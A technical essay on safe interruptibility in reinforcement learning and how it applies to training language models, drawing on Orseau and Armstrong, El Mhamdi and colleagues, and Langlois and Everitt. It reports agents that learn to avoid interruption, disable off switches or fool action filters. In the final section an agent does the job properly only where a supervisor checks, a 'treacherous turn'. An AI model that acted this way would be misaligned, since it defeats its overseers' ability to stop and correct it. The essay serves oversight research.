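# Language-model reinforcement learning as one choice or many, and what counts as an interruption

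## Background: training a language model by reward, and the worry about interruptions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions, collects numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behavior to earn more reward. Much of the early work dealt with games, robots and control problems, where an agent acts many times in a row and each action changes what it faces next. AI companies now apply the same methods to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

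Some theoretical work studies what happens when people interrupt such an agent while it is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that some learning methods come to disregard these interruptions in the long run and that at least one well-known method does not. Their agents acted over many steps. A language model that answers a single question can be seen as acting over many steps or only once, and it is not obvious that the theorems apply in both cases.

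### How a training step works

In the first years of reinforcement learning on language models, the reward usually came from a second model that imitated human ratings. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, takes the reward from a program that checks the answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early, small use of this method on about 10,000 prompts for Tülu 3, an open model, and a much larger use for DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

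A training set might contain the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with its reference answer, 408. The model writes four responses to it, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities. The responses therefore differ, with one ending in 408 and the others in 398, 418 and 428. A checker compares each final answer with the reference, usually with some allowance for formatting, and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this rule as a one-line formula for binary correctness. The update then adjusts the model's parameters, φ, to make the response ending in 408 slightly more probable and the other three slightly less, and training moves on to the next prompt. The reward doesn't show where the error occurred in a wrong response.

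### The basic terms

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is what it does there. The policy, π, gives the probability of each possible action in each state; here the policy is the language model. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) defines a Markov decision process, or MDP, as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

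The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives five steps from now adds 0.59 to the return; if γ is 1, it adds the full 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the agent gets if it starts there and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows its policy.

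### One response, two descriptions

Suppose the model answers "17 × 24 = 408". If each number and symbol is one token, the answer has six tokens, including the marker that ends the text. (A real model may split the text differently.) One can treat all six tokens as a single action, which gives a contextual bandit, or treat each token as a separate action, which gives a token-level MDP.

| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
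|---|---|---|
| What the agent faces | The prompt "What is 17 × 24?" | The prompt plus the tokens written so far, e.g. "What is 17 × 24? 17 × 24 =" |
| Action | The whole response | One token, e.g. "408" |
| Actions per episode | 1 | 6 |
| What follows an action | The episode ends | The same text with one token added, until the end marker |
| Reward | 1, because the answer is correct | 0 for the first five tokens, then 1 at the end marker |
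| What the policy gives | The probability of the response, given the prompt | The probability of the next token, given the text so far |

The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, where the agent pulls one arm, sees one payout, and the round is over. "Contextual" means that the agent sees some information before it pulls, in this case the prompt.

Both columns describe the same model, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "408" a probability of 0.4 when it reaches that token, and gives each of the other five tokens 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.31. The token-level column adds a set of intermediate states, each with a value. When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and there is no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted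 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. So the state that ends in "17 × 24 =" has a value of about 0.4. One token later, the value is close to 1 if the token was "408" and close to 0 if it was "398".

The token-level MDP is unusual because the next state is just the old text with the chosen token added at the end. In most MDPs the environment also affects what happens next, as when a robot's wheel slips or an opponent moves. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) includes this simple transition in its formal definition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents it as the main appeal of the bandit description, because the environment has no hidden workings to explore and simpler learning methods are therefore enough.

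Current papers use both descriptions. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the problem up token by token, with an episode that ends at the end marker or at a length limit. *Poly-EPO* (2026) starts from the general sequential framework but, for language models, switches to one prompt, one response and one reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the older preference-based training mixed the two, scoring whole responses as in a bandit problem while the learning algorithm worked on tokens. Lambert reports that nearly all implementations of that training set γ to 1 even under the token-level description, because the reward is for the complete response and there is no good reason to count some of its tokens for less. He expects discounting may matter again where models take real steps in sequence, such as tool calls and web browsing. There is some dispute over how much the choice of description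 changes the training update itself.

### Why interruptions can bias a learner

Orseau and Armstrong explain the worry with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The second reward is larger because the owners want the boxes carried in. But it rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, and it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, so a robot that learns from this experience will stay inside and sort. The owners didn't intend this, and the reward function was correct, but the shutdowns became part of the task the robot learned from.

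If the robot could also disable the shutdown button, the same arithmetic would favor doing so. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such problems, gives the general form. Suppose a shutdown means a return of 0 from then on. An agent that expects a positive return does better by preventing the shutdown, and an agent that expects a negative one does better by causing it. The agent has no reason to interfere only if it expects a return of exactly zero. The worry therefore requires only a learner whose estimates include the effects of the stops and an action that changes how often the stops occur, even if the agent has no fear of death or wish to survive.

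Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again. For the robot, that means going outside.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it learns. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference well because their rules are nearly identical. Both keep a table of estimated action values, and both correct one entry after each step. Q-learning's rule is:

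Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α (rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a′))

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. Sarsa's rule is:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α (rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁))

Here aₜ₊₁ is the action that actually came next.

In this example, the robot has just gone outside, for a reward of 0. It can now carry a box, which has a value of 1 in the table, or stand still, which has a value of 0. The operator presses the button and makes it stand still. Assume that γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and the old estimate for going outside is 0. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whatever the robot actually did, and raises the estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. Sarsa uses the value of the action that occurred, standing still, so the estimate stays at 0. After enough rainy days, the estimate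 for going outside is low under Sarsa but not under Q-learning.

Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy that produced the data, which here includes the operator's overrides. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

### Policy gradient: REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

The algorithms that usually train language models keep no table of action values. They belong to the policy-gradient family, which adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions in proportion to the return that followed them. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. With J(φ) for the expected return, its estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters is:

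∇J(φ) = average over sampled episodes of Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable. The factor before it determines how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

The term b(sₜ) is the baseline, a reference level for the return. Without one, only the correct response in the example would change the model, because the others have reward 0. If the trainer uses the average reward of the four responses, 0.25, as the baseline, the correct response gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A baseline makes the estimates less noisy, and it leaves their average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action being evaluated. The group average fails that condition because it includes the response's own reward. Averaging only the other three responses meets it and gives weights of +1 and −⅓,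 which are the earlier weights multiplied by 4/3.

A more elaborate baseline is a critic, a second model that predicts the value of each state. With a critic, credit can differ from token to token. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 after "17 × 24 =". The token "408" raises the value to about 1, so it gets roughly +0.6 credit, whereas "398" would have gotten −0.4. The earlier tokens barely changed the predicted value, so they get credit near zero.

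According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), trainers typically use one of two descendants of this method. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a critic and a limit on updates. It computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new version of the model to its probability under the old one. Once an update has pushed that ratio outside a set range around 1, the token stops contributing to further movement in that direction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the limit but drops the critic. It scores each response by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the response that score. In the example, the score is about +1.7 for the correct response and −0.6 for each wrong one.

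In theory these methods are on-policy, since the model learns from text it has just written. Real systems depart from this slightly. Lambert notes that trainers often take one to four update steps on each batch of responses, so by the last step the text comes from a slightly outdated model. Lambert adds that large systems often generate and train in parallel, which makes the text more outdated.

Orseau and Armstrong proved nothing about this family. They wrote in their conclusion that it was unclear whether some methods, including policy-search methods such as the one in Williams's 1992 paper, could easily be modified to be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classed policy gradient and Sarsa as not safely interruptible because both are on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt later showed that whether a learner is on-policy does not predict how it responds to overrides.

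Before applying the 2016 results to a language model, one must decide whether to describe its training as one choice or many, and which events count as interruptions. The warehouse robot can earn more later by avoiding the rain now. A model that acts once per episode has no later actions within that episode, and the theorems may apply only to processes with many steps. Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption as an event in which an action from a fixed interruption policy replaces the agent's own. People might also use the word when a training system cuts off a response that runs too long, when a tool crashes or times out halfway through a task, or when an engineer inserts tokens into a response or stops it while the model is still writing. The theorems cover these events only if they fit the definition.

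## What the 2016 theorems on interruption say and assume

There are two ways to include the warehouse robot's rainy-day shutdowns in its learning problem, and only one lets a learner ignore the shutdowns.

Suppose the shutdown is part of the environment. The robot chooses to carry a box, and half the time it gets a reward of 0. The correct value of carrying is then 0.5, and Q-learning would learn that value, because its update rule takes the maximum over later actions, not over rewards. Now suppose the button changes the robot's action. On rainy days the robot executes "shut down" instead of "carry", and the 0 goes into the table under "shut down". The entry for carrying stays at 1, because the robot earned 1 every time it carried a box.

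Orseau and Armstrong chose the second formulation, in which the agent appears to decide for itself to follow another policy for a while. They saw this as half of the solution. The other half is a learner whose updates do not reintroduce the effect of the interruptions.

Earlier proposals adjusted the agent's reward. In 2015, Armstrong suggested that designers give the agent a compensatory reward to cancel the bias from a single interruption, and Soares and colleagues used the idea to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. According to MIRI, the research institute where Armstrong was an associate, the earlier work concerned programmers who change an agent's goals, while the 2016 paper concerns programmers who intervene in its everyday activities.

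### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme is a triple ⟨I, θ, πᴵᴺᵀ⟩. The initiation function I takes the history of actions and observations and returns a number from 0 to 1 indicating whether an interruption should begin. It might return 1 when a sensor finds a robot at the edge of a cliff, or when its operator sends a signal by remote control. The designers fix these conditions in advance, so a passer-by without the remote control cannot interrupt the robot.

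The bound θₜ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often an interruption takes effect. The actual probability at step t is θₜ · I(h), where h is the history, and the system makes a fresh random draw at every step. The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ supplies the replacement action, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all motion. Together they turn the agent's own policy π, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy, into an interruptible policy:

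INTθ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

Suppose the robot would carry a box with probability 0.9 under its own policy, π, and would always stand still under the interruption policy. If the operator has pressed the button, I is 1, and with θ at 0.8 the robot carries the box with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If I is 0, the first term is zero and the robot follows π.

θ · I is the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy once someone has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly reject reading it as the probability of the press itself, which is an event in the world that reaches the agent as part of the history. I and θ are therefore part of the agent and not of the environment, whose rewards and transitions are the same with or without a button.

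The button therefore sometimes fails while θ is below 1. At θ = 0.8, one press in five has no effect on that step. If the operator holds the button down for five steps, the chance that it fails on all of them is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. This may be acceptable for a slow robot in a warehouse, but less so for a robot at the edge of a cliff.

### Safe interruptibility in symbols

During training, the interruptible policy INTθ(π) produces the history. The definition concerns the base policy π, and how well it would do from each point in that history if no further interruption ever came. Write V(π | hₜ) for the average return from following π after history hₜ, and π* for the best possible policy without interruptions. The strong version of the condition is that, with probability 1,

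V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

The weak version applies the same limit to the average of this gap over all steps so far, so the gap may reopen occasionally as long as it does so less and less often. Orseau and Armstrong took both notions from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), in which a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, while a weakly optimal one may explore forever at a falling rate. Both policies start from the same history because some mistakes are permanent. For example, a robot that has fallen down a shaft should be compared with the best policy for a robot at the bottom of the shaft.

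A base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, some sequence θₜ rising to 1 makes the gap vanish. The definition is demanding because it covers even an operator who presses the button at every step and one whose interruption policy is the worst available. The designer can choose θ to meet this requirement.

An agent that already follows π* trivially meets the definition, whatever θ is. Engineers could therefore train a robot without interruptions and add the button afterward. The theorems address the harder case of an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it.

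### Why the best interrupted policy fails

Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example that a policy that maximizes reward given that interruptions happen is not safely interruptible, even though one might expect a good learner to converge to it.

In state s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption there forces action b, which gives 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

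Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a. It earns 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With interruptions, the same policy earns 1 in s₁ and then only 1 − θ on average in s₂. Even if every later step paid the full 1, its value could not exceed

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − 0.5θ

which is 1.75 when θ is 0.5 and less when θ is larger. The policy that always takes b never enters s₂, so no interruption ever touches it, and its value is 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It is the better choice once θ is above 0.4.

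An agent that maximizes the reward it actually collects will therefore stay in s₁ and avoid the state where people can interrupt it. If the interruptions stopped, it would still collect 1.8 per step when 2 was available. This gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

The forced action comes one step after the choice between a and b, so it affects that choice only through the discounted value of the next state. If the discount factor γ were 0, the agent would compare 1 with 0.9 and choose a regardless of θ.

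### Why Q-learning passes, and the term that repairs Sarsa

The only new data in Q-learning's correction to an entry Q(s, a) are the reward and the next state. Once the agent has carried out action a in state s, the environment alone determines both, and θ has no influence on either. Interruptions change how often each entry gets a correction but not what the corrections average out to. If every entry gets infinitely many, the table converges to the solution of

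Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over next states s′ and the maximum runs over the actions a′. (The printed version in the paper's Lemma 13 leaves out γ, evidently by mistake, since the update rule has it.) In the two-state example, Q* is 2 for taking a in s₁ and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for taking b, so the agent learns to take a. Orseau and Armstrong conclude that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense.

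The argument requires the learner to record the action it actually carried out. If an interruption forces b in s₂ and the learner records the reward of 0 under a, the entry for a mixes 1s and 0s, and the bias returns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports a practical case with Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning. Rainbow ignored interruptions, as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed their code so that the update used the executed action instead of the one the agent had proposed.

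In Sarsa's update, the next action comes from πᴵᴺᵀ whenever an interruption occurs, so its table converges to the solution of a different equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[θ I(s′) Q(s′, πᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θ I(s′)) max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s′, πᴵᴺᵀ) is the average value of the actions the interruption policy would take in s′. As θ approaches 1 in the two-state example, the value of taking a in s₁ falls to 1.5 at most, because the forced action gives no reward and no state has a value above 2. The value of taking b is at least 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay in s₁ and fails the definition for the same reason as the reward-maximizing policy.

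Without interruptions, Sarsa converges to the best policy, just as Q-learning does. Its random exploratory actions also lower the values it learns, but this effect disappears as trainers reduce their frequency ε toward 0. Interruptions instead become more frequent as θ rises to 1, so their effect remains.

Orseau and Armstrong's repair, Safe Sarsa, replaces Sarsa's Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) with Q(sₜ₊₁, a′), where a′ is drawn afresh from the agent's own base policy. The agent uses a′ only to compute the update and need not carry it out. In the earlier example, where the operator made the robot stand still, Sarsa left the estimate for going outside at 0. If the robot's own policy carries a box with probability 0.9, Safe Sarsa has a 0.9 chance of drawing that action and raising the estimate to 0.45, as Q-learning did. Safe Sarsa's equation does not contain θ, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that it converges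 to the same table that Sarsa reaches without interruptions.

### The assumptions

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold under these conditions:

| Assumption | Meaning | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, communicating MDP | There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time | No mistake closes off part of the table for good |
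| Interruptions that depend on the current state | I and πᴵᴺᵀ use only the present state, not the earlier history | This shortens the proofs; most of the results do not need it |
| Bounded rewards | Every reward lies between a fixed minimum and maximum | The noise in the updates stays limited |
| Discounting | γ is constant, at least 0 and below 1 | Errors in the table shrink by a factor of γ |
| Decaying learning rates | For every state and action, the rates α add up to infinity but their squares do not | The updates can correct any starting error and still average out the noise |
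| A greedy policy in the limit | The frequency ε of random actions falls to 0 | The agent ends up taking the action that it rates best |
| Unlimited exploration | Despite interruptions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Every entry in the table keeps receiving data |
| θₜ below 1 but rising to 1 | The button may fail early on and becomes reliable in the limit | The agent still gets to try its own actions where people interrupt it |

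A rate of α = 1/n on the n-th update meets the condition on learning rates, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the sum of the squares stays below 2. A constant rate, such as the α of 0.5 in the earlier robot example, does not meet it.

Raising θ reduces exploration in the states where I is 1. If the button always worked, the agent would take only the interruption policy's actions in those states and learn nothing about other actions there. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that allow enough exploration. In one, on the n-th visit to a state, ε is c/√n and θ is 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. With m actions available, the chance of any particular action on that visit is at least (1/m) × ε × (1 − θ), which equals cc′/(mn). These chances add up to infinity, so the agent keeps taking the action. If θ instead rose as fast as 1 − 1/n, the guaranteed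 chances would add up to a finite number, and the argument would fail.

The other schedule depends only on time, with ε at c/log t and θ at 1 − c′/log t. It is so slow that with c′ = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

The theorems describe behavior in the limit. They give no number of steps after which the bias is small, and they do not cover how well an agent performs just after a person hands back control. This second gap matters for agents with internal memory, which the Markov setting leaves out. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) examines drones whose neural networks carry a summary of the past from step to step. After an override, that summary held less usable information about the task, performance dropped, and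 the risk of collision rose. Three redesigned networks coped better with overrides without losing performance in uninterrupted flights.

### A result for general environments

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that a finite communicating MDP is a strong assumption, and the last part of their paper drops it. The class of environments considered there contains every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with irreversible mistakes and those where the whole history matters.

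For such a class, Orseau and Armstrong used the agent from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which weighs all computable environments by a prior and plans for the best outcome, but AIXI does not explore enough to become even weakly optimal. The agent they used goes through a fixed list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience so far. It occasionally acts at random, for longer periods as time goes on, which lets it discover if its current model is wrong.

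The modified agent explores more often, starting a random stretch with probability roughly 1/√t instead of 1/t, and keeps to one policy between these stretches. The extra exploration allows θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) instead of 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, θ can be about 0.93 instead of 0.62.

The proof relies on random stretches that happen to run without interruption. If the agent's current model led it to do persistently worse than the best policy, some action sequence of fixed length would expose the error. By chance, the agent will complete such a sequence without interruption infinitely often, so it cannot keep the bad model forever. The agent is therefore safely interruptible in the weak sense.

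No one could build this agent, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in this class. They also proved that, for reasonable ways of discounting, no agent at all is strongly asymptotically optimal in it. The 2016 theorem about this agent counters the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down because a shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that even an agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment need not resist shutdown.

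### What the paper left open

Orseau and Armstrong left several questions open, including how interruptions affect policy-search methods, the family that REINFORCE belongs to. They also did not know whether θ could rise to 1 faster while keeping some guarantee of convergence. Langlois and Everitt later found that policy-search methods that look directly for the policy with the highest total reward do take overrides into account.

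Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour-long shutdown every night at 2 a.m., remained a problem. The agent should accept the shutdown but also prepare for it, for instance by not starting to lift a heavy box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes their approach as optimizing a hypothetical objective in which the agent will be in charge of all its future actions. The difficulty arises because an agent trained on that objective has no reason to prepare for a shutdown.

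### Updates that do not depend on θ

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn side by side. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, with Adam's car in front of Bob's. Adam sometimes takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. When Bob's car is very close, Adam is afraid to brake, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, despite the penalty for doing so. A safely interruptible learner in each car would not have prevented this, because no one interrupted Bob's car.

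With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that the agent end up optimal and put a condition on each single update. There must still be a sequence θₜ that rises to 1 and leaves room for unlimited exploration. In addition, once the current tables, the state and the action are known, θ must make no difference to the next table:

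P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

They call a learning rule neutral if θ does not appear in its formula and the data it uses do not depend on θ, given the state, the action and the current table. Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Sarsa is not neutral because it also uses the next action, which comes from the interruptible policy, but Safe Sarsa is neutral. A single agent with a neutral rule and enough exploration meets the new definition.

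This test is easier to apply than the original one because it only requires checking what goes into an update. It also guarantees less, since interruptions may still cause some entries to receive more updates than others and, where learning could settle on several outcomes, may make one of them more likely. El Mhamdi and colleagues worked with tables and left neural networks for later, warning that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

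They also show how interruptions can bias learning in a game with one state and no future (γ = 0). Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force agent A to play 0 and agent B to play 1, and B already prefers 1. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B explores (probability ε), picks 0 (probability 1/2) and is not interrupted (probability 1 − θ), so the overall probability is (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε at 0.2, that is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when θ is 0.9. Even though γ is 0 and A uses Q-learning, A's estimate depends on θ, because A sees only its own action and B's interruptions are part of A's environment. If each agent could see both actions and learned values for the pair, the estimates would not depend on θ.

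### When one may discard interrupted experience

Where agents cannot see each other's actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose giving each agent a signal after every step that shows whether an interruption affected any agent. Each agent then leaves the affected steps out of its learning. They prove that this pruning restores the property if the rule is neutral and the agents explore enough.

The proof requires the interruption to be independent of the outcome. Under the 2016 definition, the system decides whether to interrupt before the action takes place. Given the state and the joint action, an affected step is therefore no more likely than any other to have led to a good or bad result, so removing it doesn't change the proportions of outcomes. If the removal depended on where a step led, the agent would learn something false about its environment and, in the extreme case, would conclude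 that a reachable state was unreachable.

Discarding whole episodes can produce this error. The note *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between action b, worth γ/2, and action a, worth γ/3. Action a leads to a state s₁, from which the agent moves to either s₃ or the more rewarding s₄. Suppose the agent is interrupted every time it reaches s₃, and the trainer then deletes the entire episode. In the remaining data, s₁ always leads to s₄, so the estimate for a doubles to 2γ/3. With γ at 0.9, b is worth 0.45 and a is worth 0.30, but the agent now estimates a at 0.60 and prefers it. It therefore reaches s₃ more often than before, which causes more interruptions. Pruning single steps would have removed only what happened in s₃ and kept the record that s₁ sometimes leads there.

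A trainer might instead keep the episodes and reweight them to correct for the interruptions, as off-policy Monte Carlo methods do. These methods estimate values from the returns of complete episodes. Armstrong found in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that they converge to the correct values under certain conditions, but can fail to even if every possible episode occurs infinitely often.

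## What different learners do when their actions are overridden

In 2021, Langlois and Everitt built a more general model of overrides than the 2016 paper's and worked out how several kinds of learner respond to them. They ran one experiment with REINFORCE but left its analysis to future work. Policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE are the ones that matter for language models, so they need a separate derivation.

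### The modified-action MDP

A modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function, Pᴬ(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, Pᴬ equals π(a | s). In the 2016 interruption scheme, it is the mixture of π and πᴵᴺᵀ. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy.

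Pᴬ takes the whole policy as its input, not only the action probabilities in the current state. A supervisor can therefore check what the policy would do in other states, or inspect a neural network's activations, before letting the agent proceed. The model also covers unintended changes, such as a damaged motor or errors from compressing a network to fit on smaller hardware.

If overrides reduce an agent's reward, it can avoid them by steering toward states where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call the tendency to learn this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adapt its policy to avoid triggering an override in its current state, for example by choosing actions that a filter lets through. They call the tendency to learn this an adversarial policy incentive, and mention an earlier experiment by Saunders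 and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

They define both incentives with a causal diagram. The override rule affects the reward through the actions the agent executes. If the learned policy depends on the rule, a second path runs from the rule through the policy to the same reward. The agent can gain by steering if the two paths meet at or after a state, and by shaping its policy if they meet earlier, at the current action.

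### Four objectives

Standard learning objectives agree with each other in an ordinary MDP, but under overrides they can have different solutions.

Reward maximization searches for the policy with the highest average return, whatever happens to its actions. Evolution strategies do this by testing random variations of a policy and moving toward those that earn more. They use only the total reward, so an override counts like any other cause of a low score. These learners have both incentives.

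Q-learning's objective is Bellman optimality, whose equation takes the maximum over the next actions. Pᴬ does not appear in that equation, so solving it gives the best policy for the same environment without overrides. Langlois and Everitt thus extend the 2016 result on Q-learning to overrides that depend on the agent's policy.

The policy-value objective replaces the maximum with the value of the action that comes next:

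Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Under overrides, the next action a′ in Sarsa's update is ambiguous, because it could come from π or from Pᴬ. If it comes from π, the objective is the virtual policy value, which overrides again do not affect. Virtual Sarsa uses this rule, which is the same as Safe Sarsa's. If a′ comes from Pᴬ, the objective is the empirical policy value, and the learner is ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa. It takes account of overrides at later steps, so it steers away from them. But it chooses its current action as if nothing could replace it, so it does not shape its policy to avoid triggering an override at that step.

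| Objective | Example | Steers away from states with overrides? | Shapes its policy to avoid triggering them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Langlois and Everitt proved that if Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa store their values in a table and have the same unlimited exploration as in the 2016 theorems, they converge to the values for the environment without overrides.

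Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they may not have one. In the paper's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same choice, with γ at 0.9. The override turns action 3 into action 2 only when the policy picks action 3 with certainty. For an agent that always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to action 3. Once it always picks action 3, the override lowers that action's value to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back to action 1. A policy that mixes actions 1 and 3 is not a solution either, because action 3 is worth more than 2 whenever its probability is below 1.

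### Why "on-policy" does not settle the matter

Langlois and Everitt object to the on-policy explanation in *AI Safety Gridworlds* because three learners they count as on-policy (Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies) each respond differently when their actions are overridden.

Part of this disagreement is about what "on-policy" means. Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy. But when overrides occur, the data come from a different policy, the empirical one. If "on-policy" means learning the value of the policy that produced the data, Virtual Sarsa is off-policy, and the older explanation correctly sorts these learners into those that ignore overrides and those that don't. That explanation still doesn't distinguish Empirical Sarsa from evolution strategies.

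The older explanation has another weakness. Q-learning is off-policy under any of the definitions of that term, yet it accounts for overrides if the trainer records proposed actions instead of executed ones. Predicting what a learner will do requires knowing both the equation it solves and which action the trainer records.

### An imperfect supervisor

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions on a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both. In simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for doing the job properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw. In reality, it gets 2 and 3 respectively. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor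 aborts the real job and the agent gets −3.

Each of the four learners had 100 training runs of 10 million steps. Every run of a given learner ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the task's rewards and the 10% chance of a switch.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
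| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the job properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Doing the job properly in both places would earn 1.8 on average. Three of the learners started out choosing reality and doing the job properly there because of how their code broke ties. They then learned policies that earned less.

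Only the evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor was looking and badly elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent performs worse than it could in a test and so gains access to a higher-stakes situation. Finding this policy took orders of magnitude more data than the other learners needed.

Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, even though they earn the least, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious. This is a good argument if someone watches the training and fixes the reward. Otherwise, the supervisor only blocks the behavior. Neither learner stops trying, and both would exploit the flaw as soon as the supervisor was gone.

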